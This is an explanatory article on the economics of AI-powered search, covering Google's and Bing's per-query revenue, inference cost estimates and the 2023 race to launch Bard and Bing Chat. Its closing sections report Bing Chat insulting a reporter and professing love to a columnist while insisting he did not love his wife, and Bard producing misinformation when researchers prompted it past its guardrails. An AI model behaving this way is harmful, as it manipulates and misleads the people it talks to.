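# Microsoft's Bing and Google in AI search since 2023: incentives, spending and market results

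## How web search earned money and who held the market before 2023

Web search engines find internet pages that match what a user types or says. Google has held most of this business for two decades, and Microsoft's engine, Bing, has trailed it since 2009. In February 2023 Microsoft added a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a question, to Bing. The model came from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft hoped to win users from Google, and Google hurried out its own AI products. Both companies have since spent heavily on AI in search and on the data centres behind it. Most people still used Google, and ChatGPT became a bigger rival to Google than Bing had ever been.

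A search engine earns a few cents at a time on queries that cost very little to answer, which is why Microsoft thought challenging Google was worthwhile and why the challenge worried Google.

### From a query to a page of results

Most of the work behind a results page happens before the user types anything. Google's guide for website owners divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Crawlers are programs that visit public web pages, follow the links on them and download what they find. Indexing software then analyses the text, images and video, picks a main version when a page has several copies, and stores the result in a database called the index. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of pages.

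When someone types "waterproof walking boots", the search engine looks for matching pages in its index rather than on the live web. It ranks them by relevance, with some allowance for the user's location and device. Websites cannot pay for a higher place in this ranking.

The money comes from an auction, a separate process that runs in the same fraction of a second. Shops and boot makers have already told Google which search words they want to advertise on and the most they will pay for a click. The auction software multiplies each bid by an estimate of the ad's quality, mainly the chance that a user will click on it. Suppose one shop bids $2.00 and its ad has a 5% chance of a click, while another bids $3.00 and its ad has a 3% chance. Showing the first ad is worth 10 cents on average and showing the second is worth 9 cents, so the lower bidder gets the better position. It pays only if the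 user clicks, and then roughly the smallest amount that would have kept it ahead, here $1.80. This is a simplified version of Google's formula, which has more inputs, including minimum prices.

A search engine's revenue is the number of paid clicks times the average price per click. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that in 2022 paid clicks rose 10% and the price per click fell 1%, which together account for that year's 9% growth in search revenue. Many queries earn nothing. Advertisers bid little on a question about the capital of Peru, for example, and queries from poorer countries earn less than those from rich ones.

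Crawling the web, maintaining the index and paying engineers cost about the same whether a search engine answers a million queries a day or a billion. Alphabet describes the cost of running its technical infrastructure as "generally less variable", meaning that it does not move closely with revenue. Each additional ordinary query uses only a little computing and electricity, so it costs Google almost nothing within the capacity it has already built. A smaller engine has to spread its own crawling and indexing costs over far fewer queries.

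### What Google earned on a query in 2022

Revenue per query is search advertising revenue divided by the number of queries. Alphabet reported $162.45 billion in 2022 revenue for the line it calls "Google Search & other". That line also includes advertising on Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so it somewhat overstates revenue from web search alone.

The number of queries is much harder to determine, because Alphabet's accounts do not give it. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the best-known estimate from the time, citing sources who put Google's traffic at about 320,000 queries a second. At that rate, Google would handle 10.1 trillion queries a year and earn 1.61 cents in revenue on each.

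That count looks too high. In March 2025 Google reported more than 5 trillion searches a year, and the volume is unlikely to have halved while search revenue kept growing. The higher count may include automated requests or other traffic that Google leaves out. BestHub's *The Economics of Large Language Models and Their Impact on Search*, a summary that gives little detail on its method, puts revenue per query much higher, at 4.8 cents. If that figure is based on the same revenue, it implies about 3.4 trillion queries.

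| Queries a year | Where the count comes from | Google's revenue per query, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 trillion | 320,000 a second, from Patel and Ahmad | 1.6 cents |
| 5 trillion | Google's round number of 2025, applied to 2022 | 3.2 cents |
| 3.4 trillion | Implied by the figure in BestHub | 4.8 cents |

Three to five cents is the more plausible range, although the lower figure of 1.6 cents shaped much of the argument in early 2023.

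Patel and Ahmad then estimated profit by applying the 2022 operating margin of Google Services, 34%, to the revenue of 1.61 cents per query. This gives a cost of 1.06 cents and a profit of about 0.55 cents per query. Google Services contains YouTube, phones and the app store as well as search, and the cost figure averages all the division's expenses, including salaries, so it is much higher than what one extra query costs Google. With 5 trillion queries, the same method gives a profit of about 1.1 cents per query.

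### Paying for the query to arrive

A search engine has to receive a query before it can earn money from it. Many people search from a browser's address bar or a box on their phone's home screen. Those queries go to the default engine, which the maker of the browser or phone chooses. Users can change the default, but many never do.

Google pays browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to send it queries. Alphabet reports these payments as part of its traffic acquisition cost, or TAC, which was $48.96 billion in 2022, or 22% of its advertising revenue. Companies and analysts often quote revenue minus TAC and label it "ex-TAC". The 22% overstates the share of search ad revenue that Google paid out, because TAC also covers payments to other companies' websites that carry ads placed by Google, and those sites keep most of the money from their ads. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*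 (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of $26 billion a year for Google's payments for default positions on browsers and Android phones, taken from the 2024 court ruling that Google was an illegal monopolist.

Much of Google's traffic acquisition cost (TAC) is a share of advertising revenue. If a query from a partner's browser produces no paid click, Google owes the partner no share on it. TAC can therefore be very large and still leave Google with a profit on every query that earns revenue. A language model, by contrast, costs money to run on every query it answers, including those that earn nothing.

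### What a language model adds to the bill

A large language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. This learning stage, called training, happens once or every so often. Inference, which is using the trained model to produce an answer, happens for every question. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* notes that a single query typically costs little, but users can query one model billions of times a day. Inference cost, the computing cost of one answer, therefore matters a lot in search.

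The model handles text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. It writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Patel and Ahmad assumed that ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters. A list of links doesn't require generating text this way, because the titles and snippets already exist. The software only has to find and order them, and it can store the results of a popular query for the next person who types it. Google had used language models in search for years, but mostly for work it could do once and reuse for many users, such as turning pages into numbers that make them easier to match with queries.

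Patel and Ahmad estimated ChatGPT's inference cost from the hardware it would need. They assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day. Serving them would take 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 chips at $1 an hour each, or $694,444 a day, which is 0.36 cents per response. Almost every input was a guess, including an average response of 2,000 tokens and chips that sat idle half the time, and they invited readers to challenge the assumptions. Their estimate fits what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said. FBC News' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes a cost of "a couple or more cents per conversation", and a conversation of six responses at 0.36 cents each would cost about two cents.

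The effect on Google's profit depends on how many queries it handles, which is uncertain. On Patel and Ahmad's figures, a cost of 0.36 cents would use up about two thirds of the profit on an average query. At 5 trillion queries a year, it would use up about one third, still a large share to lose on Google's main product. Google bears this cost on every query that gets a generated answer, whether or not the query earns advertising revenue.

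Search answers are also shorter than the responses in that model. In SemiAnalysis' *Peeling the Onion's Layers*, a follow-up from the same month, 84 answers from the new Bing averaged about 350 tokens. If cost fell in proportion to length, each would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

The need for accurate, current answers pushes the cost back up. A model that answers from its training alone gets facts wrong and has no information about later events. Stanford HAI's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-Powered Web Search* describes a model that, when asked about Stanford University, gets the founding year wrong (it is 1885). The usual remedy, called grounding, is to run an ordinary search first and give the model text from the resulting pages to base its answer on. Grounding reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and the company pays for both the search and the model's processing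 of several extra pages of text.

### Google and Bing at the end of 2022

Google held about 90% of web search worldwide, a figure Allcott and colleagues still used in January 2026. Bing had around 3%. Microsoft launched Bing in 2009 to replace Live Search and soon afterwards agreed to supply Yahoo's search results, but Bing never came close to Google's share. Even on desktop computers in the United States, where Bing did best, published estimates put Google's share of searches between 61% and 80%. *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's position there as stable for over 14 years.

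Their own measurement shows that market share depends heavily on whom one counts. They recruited 926 US residents, who let a browser extension record their browsing from August to December 2020. Google received 71.8% of the group's queries on general search engines and Bing received 23.8%, many times its worldwide share. Only 11.2% of the participants preferred Bing, however, so a fairly small group must have done a lot of searching on it. The extension ran in desktop browsers and missed phones, the vast majority of which use Google by default.

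Google's lead over Microsoft was wider in revenue than among American desktop users. Microsoft took in $11.6 billion from search and news advertising in the financial year that ended in June 2022, about one fourteenth of Google's search revenue for the calendar year. Goldman (2023), in *Driven by ChatGPT, Microsoft and Google debut the next generation of search*, an article for the market research firm eMarketer, forecast that Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu would together earn $161.22 billion from search advertising in 2023, with over 91% going to Google and less than $14.5 billion to Microsoft and Baidu combined. The three-company total is smaller than the figure Alphabet reported for Google alone in 2022, so eMarketer must count more narrowly, probably by subtracting traffic acquisition costs (TAC).

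Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became the supplier of its computing power. In February 2023, Dawn's *AI supercharges battle of web search titans Google and Microsoft* described the investment as "multibillion-dollar". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to Patel and Ahmad, the chatbot had over 100 million active users in January 2023 and had grown faster than any earlier application. Patel and Ahmad considered Google's language models the best, but Google had not yet offered the public a chatbot.

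## February 2023: Microsoft puts a language model into Bing

On February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft presented a new Bing at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft (2023) described it as combining better search, written answers, a chatbot and a writing tool in one product. When a user asked how to replace the eggs in a cake, Bing still showed links, but in a column to their right it also showed an answer that a language model had put together from those websites. A separate chat page took follow-up questions and could draft an email or a five-day itinerary for Hawaii. Microsoft also put the chatbot in a sidebar of its Edge browser, where it could summarise the page a user had open.

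Few people had full access at first. According to *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, anyone with a desktop computer could try a limited number of queries and then had to join a waiting list. Microsoft promised to admit millions within weeks.

Microsoft told users that ordinary search often fails. It estimated that people make 10 billion queries a day worldwide and that half go unanswered, because search engines find websites well but handle complicated questions badly. Microsoft did not explain how it had counted unanswered queries.

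### How Bing and the OpenAI model worked together

OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, that one of the first things he asked it to do was translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then English, in a single request. The result persuaded him that the model would change search. He would not say whether the model was GPT-4, the expected successor to the one behind ChatGPT. By May, Microsoft (2023) was naming GPT-4 as one of the models in Bing.

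Microsoft called the system Prometheus, and Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search, described it in the company's *Building the New Bing*. A program called the Bing Orchestrator used the model to turn a user's request into several ordinary queries. For one of Microsoft's sample requests, an anniversary trip to Europe in September leaving from London, these might have covered September weather and flights from London. Bing ran the queries on its index and gave the model text from the results, and the Orchestrator could repeat the process with new queries. The model then wrote an answer from that text, with links in its sentences to the pages it had used. Where it helped, the system added one of Bing's ready-made answers, such as a weather forecast.

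This technique, called grounding, let Bing answer questions about events more recent than the model's training. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* describes a test on the morning after the launch, in which Bing had information about a basketball record from the night before. Even with grounding, Bing also made up a whole paragraph and attributed it to Stratechery's author, Ben Thompson.

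Grounding also made each answer more expensive, and Ribas planned to give the model four times as much retrieved text to make its answers more accurate. When Thompson asked for code that used a newer version of some software, Bing took several minutes.

Some members of the Bing team wanted to keep the familiar results page and add a written answer when it was useful, while others wanted conversation to replace the list of links. Ribas noticed that the first group cited searches for a particular website, while the second cited shopping and travel research. The team built both modes and let users switch between them. Microsoft thus accepted from the start that many queries did not need a chatbot, which affects the cost of competing in AI search.

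### What Microsoft hoped to earn

On a call with investors on the afternoon of the launch, Phil Ockenden, Microsoft's finance chief for Windows, devices and search, said that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue to the company (*New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). Advertisers had spent over $500 billion on digital ads in 2022, about 40% of it on search, which makes a search market of about $200 billion.

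An extra $2 billion would have added about a sixth to Microsoft's yearly revenue from search and news advertising. Google would have lost about 1.2% of its search revenue if the whole percentage point had come from Google. Microsoft would still have had to pay for generating the answers and for traffic acquisition cost (TAC) out of the $2 billion. The percentage point is a share of advertisers' spending, not of queries. Microsoft's search and news advertising came to nearly 6% of that $200 billion, while Bing had about 3% of the world's queries, probably because so many of its users were on Windows PCs in rich countries.

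Ockenden expected revenue to grow because more people would use Bing and advertisers would pay more per ad, since a conversation reveals more about what the user wants. He admitted that the new Bing would cost more to run. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the extra users would still add to profit. She said Bing ran on the same AI computing platform as Microsoft's cloud and office products, so the company did not need to predict which product would earn the money back. If Bing failed to attract users, Microsoft could use the chips for other work.

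Nadella described the same opportunity in interviews that week. He told The Verge that Bing was already profitable with very little share, so all he wanted was "a few users and a little bit more gross margin" each day. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. In *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, an interview with Fortt, he called search the most profitable large software business and said his priority was to rethink it. He did not talk of dethroning Google. He predicted to the Financial Times that the gross margin of search would "drop forever", which had not happened by 2025, judging by the operating margin of Google Services. He also told the newspaper that he would accept lower earnings from search in return for a chance at Google's business, and he called the contest "asymmetric" because Google had to defend all of its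 margin.

### The margin asymmetry argument

Nadella's reasoning, which this reference calls the margin asymmetry argument, rests on five premises:

1. An answer from a language model costs more than a page of links, and the company pays that cost every time.
2. Users like these answers enough that a search engine without them will lose queries.
3. Search is free to users, so the company can't charge them for the added cost, and the answers do not bring in enough extra advertising to cover it.
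4. The leader handles far more queries than the challenger, so the same change costs it far more.
5. The challenger earns more on each query it wins than the answers cost, and wins enough queries to cover the added cost on those it already had.

If all five are true, Google loses money whether it pays for the answers or loses the queries. Microsoft gains overall even if it takes only a small part of Google's business.

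A small model shows how much depends on the numbers. Let m be the profit on an ordinary query, meaning the revenue lost minus the costs saved if the query goes elsewhere. Let c be the added cost of one AI answer and s the share of queries that get one. Let L be the share of its queries the leader would lose if it did nothing.

Suppose the leader has N queries and keeps all of them if it offers AI answers too. Its profit is then N × (m − s × c). If it does nothing, its profit is N × (1 − L) × m. Matching the challenger therefore pays when

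s × c < L × m

The number of queries, N, cancels out because a search leader's bill for AI answers and its losses from doing nothing both grow in proportion to its size. Google's size made the sums frighteningly large, but it did not make responding any less worthwhile.

This test also differs from that of Patel and Ahmad, who argued that Google's search business would become very unprofitable unless an AI answer cost well under half a cent. A leader can be right to match a rival even if its profit falls a lot, as long as it would fall further if it didn't. Their figure for Google's average profit, about 0.55 cents per query, also understates m because it subtracts salaries and other costs that Google would still have to pay after losing a query.

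Now give the challenger n queries of its own, the same profit per query and the same AI costs. If it gains G queries, attacking pays when

G × (m − s × c) > n × s × c

The left side is the profit on the new queries after paying for their AI answers. The right side is the cost of AI answers for queries the challenger already had. Being small helps the challenger because a small n keeps that cost low.

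The weak point is G, because it depends on how the leader responds. If the leader ignores the attack, G can be as large as L × N. If the leader matches it quickly and keeps every user, G is zero and the challenger has only raised its own costs. On the investor call, Kash Rangan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, raised this problem by asking why Microsoft should benefit more than anyone else when he could count at least half a dozen well-funded AI projects. Hood replied that few companies had invested as much at every level, from data centres to applications. That was a good answer about start-ups but a weaker one about Google, which also had data centres and language models, as well as a much larger search business.

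### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has 3 trillion queries a year and the challenger 100 billion, a ratio of 30 to 1, close to that of Google and Bing. Both earn 2 cents per query, so before fixed costs the leader makes $60 billion a year and the challenger $2 billion. An AI answer costs an extra 0.4 cents, and half of all queries get one, so the average added cost is 0.2 cents per query.

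Matching the challenger then costs the leader $6 billion a year, which is worthwhile only if the leader would otherwise lose more than 10% of its queries. The challenger pays $0.2 billion for AI answers to its existing users. It earns 1.8 cents on each new query, so it needs about 11 billion new queries, or 0.4% of the leader's total, to break even.

| Queries the leader would lose by doing nothing | Cost to the leader of doing nothing | Cost to the leader of matching | Leader's better choice | Change in challenger's profit |
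|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.1 billion | $6 billion | Do nothing | −$0.1 billion |
| 5% | $3 billion | $6 billion | Do nothing | +$2.5 billion |
| 15% | $9 billion | $6 billion | Match | −$0.2 billion |

The challenger does best with a product that is good, but not good enough to make the leader copy it. When 5% of the leader's queries are at risk, the leader saves $3 billion by giving them up rather than matching the product, and the challenger more than doubles its profit. When 15% are at risk, the leader matches the product and the challenger ends up worse off than before.

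The attack could still be worthwhile in two cases. If the challenger holds 15% of the leader's queries for a year before the leader responds, it earns an extra $7.9 billion that year. If some users stay after the leader has caught up, even 1% of the leader's queries would add about $0.3 billion a year to the challenger's profit. Either case makes Nadella's "few users" plausible. The model does not include other possibilities, such as the lost queries going to ChatGPT instead of Bing, or better answers leading people to search less.

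Nadella told The Verge he hoped Google would respond to the new Bing, although by this reasoning Microsoft should have wanted the opposite. He wanted Google to "show that they can dance", and he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made it do so. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) reported that Google was already treating ChatGPT as a "code red" emergency. Nadella may have thought that Google would respond whatever he said. He may also have wanted something besides Bing's profits.

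### Raising rivals' costs, and Arrow's replacement effect

Nadella's invitation would make more sense if Microsoft gained simply from Google's costs rising. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, for instance by tying up a supplier they depend on. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and the firm takes the sales they lose.

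The margin asymmetry argument doesn't depend on Microsoft profiting from Google's higher costs. Microsoft gains from the queries it wins, and it would gain most if Google spent nothing. Google also couldn't pass higher costs on to users, who pay nothing, so Microsoft couldn't profit from those costs in the usual way.

Patel and Ahmad of SemiAnalysis estimated that Google paid Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on its devices. They suggested that a stronger Bing could bid for the same position and force Google to pay more, even if Microsoft lost.

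*Shots Fired Between Tech Behemoths in the AI Dance Battle*, a newsletter article from the week of the launch, argued that Google had used its search profits to support Gmail, Google Docs and the Chrome browser, all of which took users from Microsoft. Lower margins in search would therefore help Microsoft in those markets and in cloud computing. This is possible, but nothing Nadella said that week shows that he planned it. Google was also rich enough that it could keep funding a promising product if its search profit fell.

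In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new profit partly replaces profit the monopolist was already making. This replacement effect would apply to search if a written answer replaced paid links that a user would have clicked. The article on the "dance battle" quotes a similar warning from the creator of Gmail, who wrote in December 2022 that Google couldn't fully deploy AI "without destroying the most valuable part of their business".

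Google feared that AI answers would drive away ad clicks, which is Arrow's problem, and that they would add inference costs. Either could happen without the other, and c in the model includes both. If each AI answer in the worked example also loses 0.4 cents of advertising revenue, matching costs the leader $12 billion and pays only when more than 20% of queries are at risk.

Thompson raised this with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nearly every demonstration at the launch had gone straight to the chat page, where users no longer choose among the links that advertisers have bid for. Scott replied that gaining share would be great for Microsoft even if the ads earned less than those in normal search. Nadella had told The Verge that Microsoft's similar move from selling server software to selling cloud services was painful because cloud computing had about a quarter of the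 margin. In search, Microsoft had little profit to lose.

### What analysts thought AI answers would cost Google

In February 2023, analysts estimated that using a language model in search would cost Google between $3 billion and $36 billion a year. The highest estimate came from a thought experiment by Patel and Ahmad in which Google answered every query with the ChatGPT of the time. They said this would never happen. At 0.36 cents for each of 10.1 trillion queries a year, it would have cost $36 billion and cut their estimate of Google's search profit from $55.5 billion to $19.5 billion. Google would also have needed 4.1 million of Nvidia's A100 chips, in servers costing over $100 billion.

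The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Google handled 3.3 trillion queries in 2022 and that an ordinary query cost about a fifth of a cent. Reuters reported that the bank projected $6 billion in extra expenses by 2024 if half of all queries got 50-word AI answers. That implies 0.36 cents per answer, the same as Patel and Ahmad's figure. Their total was $36 billion only because they assumed three times as many queries and AI answers to all of them instead of half.

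Microsoft's count supports the smaller volume. Ten billion queries a day across all search engines is about 3.7 trillion a year, and Google's nine-tenths share of that would be 3.3 trillion. Patel and Ahmad's count would give Google alone nearly 28 billion a day. With the 5 trillion queries a year that Google announced in 2025, their method gives $18 billion and Morgan Stanley's gives $9 billion.

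John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. If a standard search cost a fifth of a cent, as Morgan Stanley estimated, an AI answer would cost 2 cents, or 1.8 cents more. If half of 3.3 trillion queries got such an answer, Google would pay about $30 billion more a year. This may be too high, because an "exchange" could include several questions and replies. Morgan Stanley's analysts thought AI queries might cost five times as much on average, and Boughedda reports that they put the added cost at between 0.22 and 2.2 cents. Their $6 billion estimate uses a figure near the bottom of that range.

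The Swiss bank UBS gave an even wider range, estimating that Google would pay an extra 0.3 to 2.8 cents for each query answered by its new chatbot, Bard, according to MediaPost's *UBS Analysts Estimate Costs Of Google Bard On Search Queries*. UBS expected Bard to answer only 10–20% of queries.

| Estimate | Google's queries a year | Share with an AI answer | Added cost per AI answer | Added cost a year |
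|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Ahmad, thought experiment | 10.1 trillion | 100% | 0.36 cents | $36 billion |
| SemiAnalysis, four days later | 10.1 trillion | 80% | 0.04 cents (implied) | $3 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | 3.3 trillion | 50% | 0.36 cents (implied) | $6 billion |
| Hennessy's tenfold figure, with Morgan Stanley's volume and share | 3.3 trillion | 50% | 1.8 cents | $30 billion |
| UBS, with Morgan Stanley's volume | 3.3 trillion | 10–20% | 0.3 to 2.8 cents | $1 billion to $18 billion |

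SemiAnalysis reached $3 billion by correcting the $36 billion figure from its own thought experiment. It assumed that a fifth of queries would need no language model, which lowers the total to about $29 billion. It also allowed for Bing's shorter answers, which lowers the total to about $5 billion if cost is proportional to length. The rest of the reduction must come from Google's own chips, which would have to be about 40% cheaper to use than Nvidia's. Google would still have to spend around $20 billion on hardware.

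Some people confused the cost of a query with the cost of a conversation. On Microsoft's investor call, Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss mentioned a couple of cents per query and 10 billion queries a day, which would come to over $70 billion a year. Thompson repeated the per-query figure to Sam Altman, who corrected him.

### Objections in early 2023

One objection to the margin asymmetry argument is that Google would choose which queries to answer. Someone who types "Wikipedia" wants the website, and a written paragraph would only slow them down. SemiAnalysis noted that the 2,000 most common search terms accounted for 12.2% of all searches. UBS based its 10–20% estimate on Google's statement that Bard would handle questions with no single right answer, and on how often Google already showed an extract from a website above its results. In the worked example, giving AI answers to 10% of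 queries instead of 50% cuts the leader's bill from $6 billion to $1.2 billion. Matching is then worth the expense once 2% of queries are at risk.

The objection assumes that Google can identify the queries it would otherwise lose and use AI to answer only those. Google could also use AI on too many queries. Morgan Stanley's analysts warned that Google seemed to be putting AI deeper into its ordinary results than they had expected, and that each additional 10% of queries would cost about $1.2 billion. But many of the queries at risk were worth little. Google had reported that about 80% of searches showed no ads at the top of the results. Losing an unprofitable query would cost Google almost nothing unless the user also started using Bing for profitable searches, such as shopping for a laptop.

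Google also designed its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while Microsoft and OpenAI ran their models on Nvidia's. Google's lower cost per answer made it easier to match Bing than in the model, where both companies have the same cost c. Google saved more by using a smaller language model for Bard. SemiAnalysis thought Google was wrong to cut costs before it knew what users wanted, and that it would lose to a better product from a company willing to spend more.

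The strongest objection was that the cost would soon fall. Hennessy called inference cost "a couple year problem at worst". UBS had evidence of faster progress in OpenAI's statement that it had cut the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% between December and March. Richard Socher, who ran the small search engine You.com, said that adding AI chat and other new features had raised its expenses by 30–50%, far less than tenfold. Microsoft's executives also tried to reassure investors. Hood expected costs to decline with scale, and Scott said Bing's were already low enough for advertising to cover them. Costs fell steeply in 2024 and 2025.

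Cheaper AI answers reduced Microsoft's costs, but they also removed Google's reason to hold back. Suppose the cost of an answer in the worked example falls by 90% for both companies, and the leader gives AI answers to only 10% of its queries. Matching the challenger then costs the leader $0.12 billion a year, which is worthwhile if it would otherwise lose at least 0.2% of its queries. The most the challenger can gain without provoking a response falls from about $5 billion a year to $0.1 billion. Microsoft's advantage therefore had to come from the period before Google caught up, which Hennessy estimated at two years or less.

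## 2023: The rush to release and what went wrong

Microsoft and Google released their chatbots about six weeks apart in early 2023, both over objections from employees whose job was to look for risks.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google could have offered the public a chatbot years earlier. In 2020 it published a paper on one called Meena, which an engineer, Daniel De Freitas, had started as a side project. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes how the team asked to release Meena, even in a limited form, and Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Executives also feared that a bad demonstration would damage Google's reputation and search advertising. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer developed the chatbot further under the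 name LaMDA, then left in late 2021, frustrated that the public still couldn't use it.

About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that letting people mass-produce AI content without controls would not be responsible "at this stage". Fortune (2023) contrasted his position with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

In December 2022 someone in Google's management declared a "code red" and told employees to shift time and resources to AI. In The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), Pichai denied that it was him but said others had probably sent emails using the phrase. Google also created a fast-track review for AI products, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a proposed "green lane" that would shorten the assessment of possible harms. Three years later, Goldman (2025) reported in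 *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that OpenAI's chief executive now felt threatened by Google.

Google scored products on their readiness for release, and Jen Gennai led the group that checked them against the company's AI principles. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report that drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, says Gennai told her group in a meeting that December that child safety still needed a score of 100%, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

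In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai described another meeting, at which Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives that releasing AI was now the company's priority. She said his message was "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." According to the Times article, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, some of the executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

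### Bard and the telescope error

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft's event in Redmond, and at first gave only selected testers access. On February 8 it showed Bard again at an event in Paris, which Google said it had originally planned as a presentation of regional search features.

Just before the Paris event, Reuters found a mistake in Google's advertisement. In the short video, Bard was asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope might interest a nine-year-old. One of its answers was that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took those in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value, according to RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*.

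The mistake was trivial, and Microsoft's demonstration that week had also contained factual errors. Investors had other reasons to sell. The Paris presentation gave no date for adding Bard to search, while Microsoft had already let some people use the new Bing. Investors may also have been thinking about costs. Morgan Stanley's estimate for AI answers was $6 billion a year. If Google had to pay that for ever, the cost would be worth about $100 billion today at a discount rate of 6%, roughly the same as the fall in Alphabet's market value. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that a modest permanent cut in search profit was enough to justify a fall of that size.

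Google's employees reacted more harshly than investors did. Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023) quotes posts from an internal forum, including one in which an employee asked Pichai to return to "a long-term outlook". Later in February, an employee wrote in a message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note. Internal testers had found that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash.

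In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended that Google block Bard's release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the list. She said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that a group of senior leaders had made the decision. In both accounts, the reviewers thought Bard was not ready. Google released it to some users on March 21.

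Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Pichai had warned staff that "things will go wrong". Two weeks later, a research group got Bard to produce misinformation on 8 out of 10 topics, Prakash (2023) reported in *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails*. Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars and promised a better model.

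Google also reorganised to move faster. Managers on the Bard team used the phrase "Bard speed", and The Information reported that legal reviews could now take a day and that features that once took a quarter now took a week. In April Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, which had been separate since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a newspaper report based on interviews with 11 current and former employees, describes the merger as part of an overhaul meant to launch products quickly. Google relaxed its requirements for releasing experimental tools to small groups. The merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, produced the Gemini model that Google announced in December 2023.

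### Sydney

Microsoft's trouble came within days of the launch, when people who had held long conversations with Bing Chat began publishing its alarming replies. The chatbot insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In messages to Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, professed love for him and insisted that he did not love his wife. When he changed the subject to buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, then made more declarations of love. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), an NPR story, describes both cases.

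Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that the trouble appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

This explanation fits the way Bing Chat worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), before each reply the model received search results, the user's new message, the recent conversation and a "metaprompt", a standing set of instructions from Microsoft. As a conversation grew, the earlier exchanges made up more of that text, so one strange reply made another more likely. In a chat about someone's feelings, the search results contained little that could correct the model. Starting a new conversation removed the history.

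On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each user to 50 chat turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) gives the limit per conversation as five turns, a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen problems. Within days, Microsoft raised this limit to six and added a setting that let users choose between "precise" and "creative" replies. It then raised the limit in steps, to 30 turns by June. Microsoft also continued to expand access, bringing Bing Chat to phones on February 22 and ending the waiting list in May.

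### What Microsoft knew before the launch

From late summer 2022, Microsoft worked with OpenAI on "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Its own experts ran several more rounds on Bing Chat itself. Microsoft also developed an automated test in which one program played the user, following templates written by specialists, and GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive who presented the new Bing, told NPR that the company had not expected people to spend hours talking to the chatbot about personal matters.

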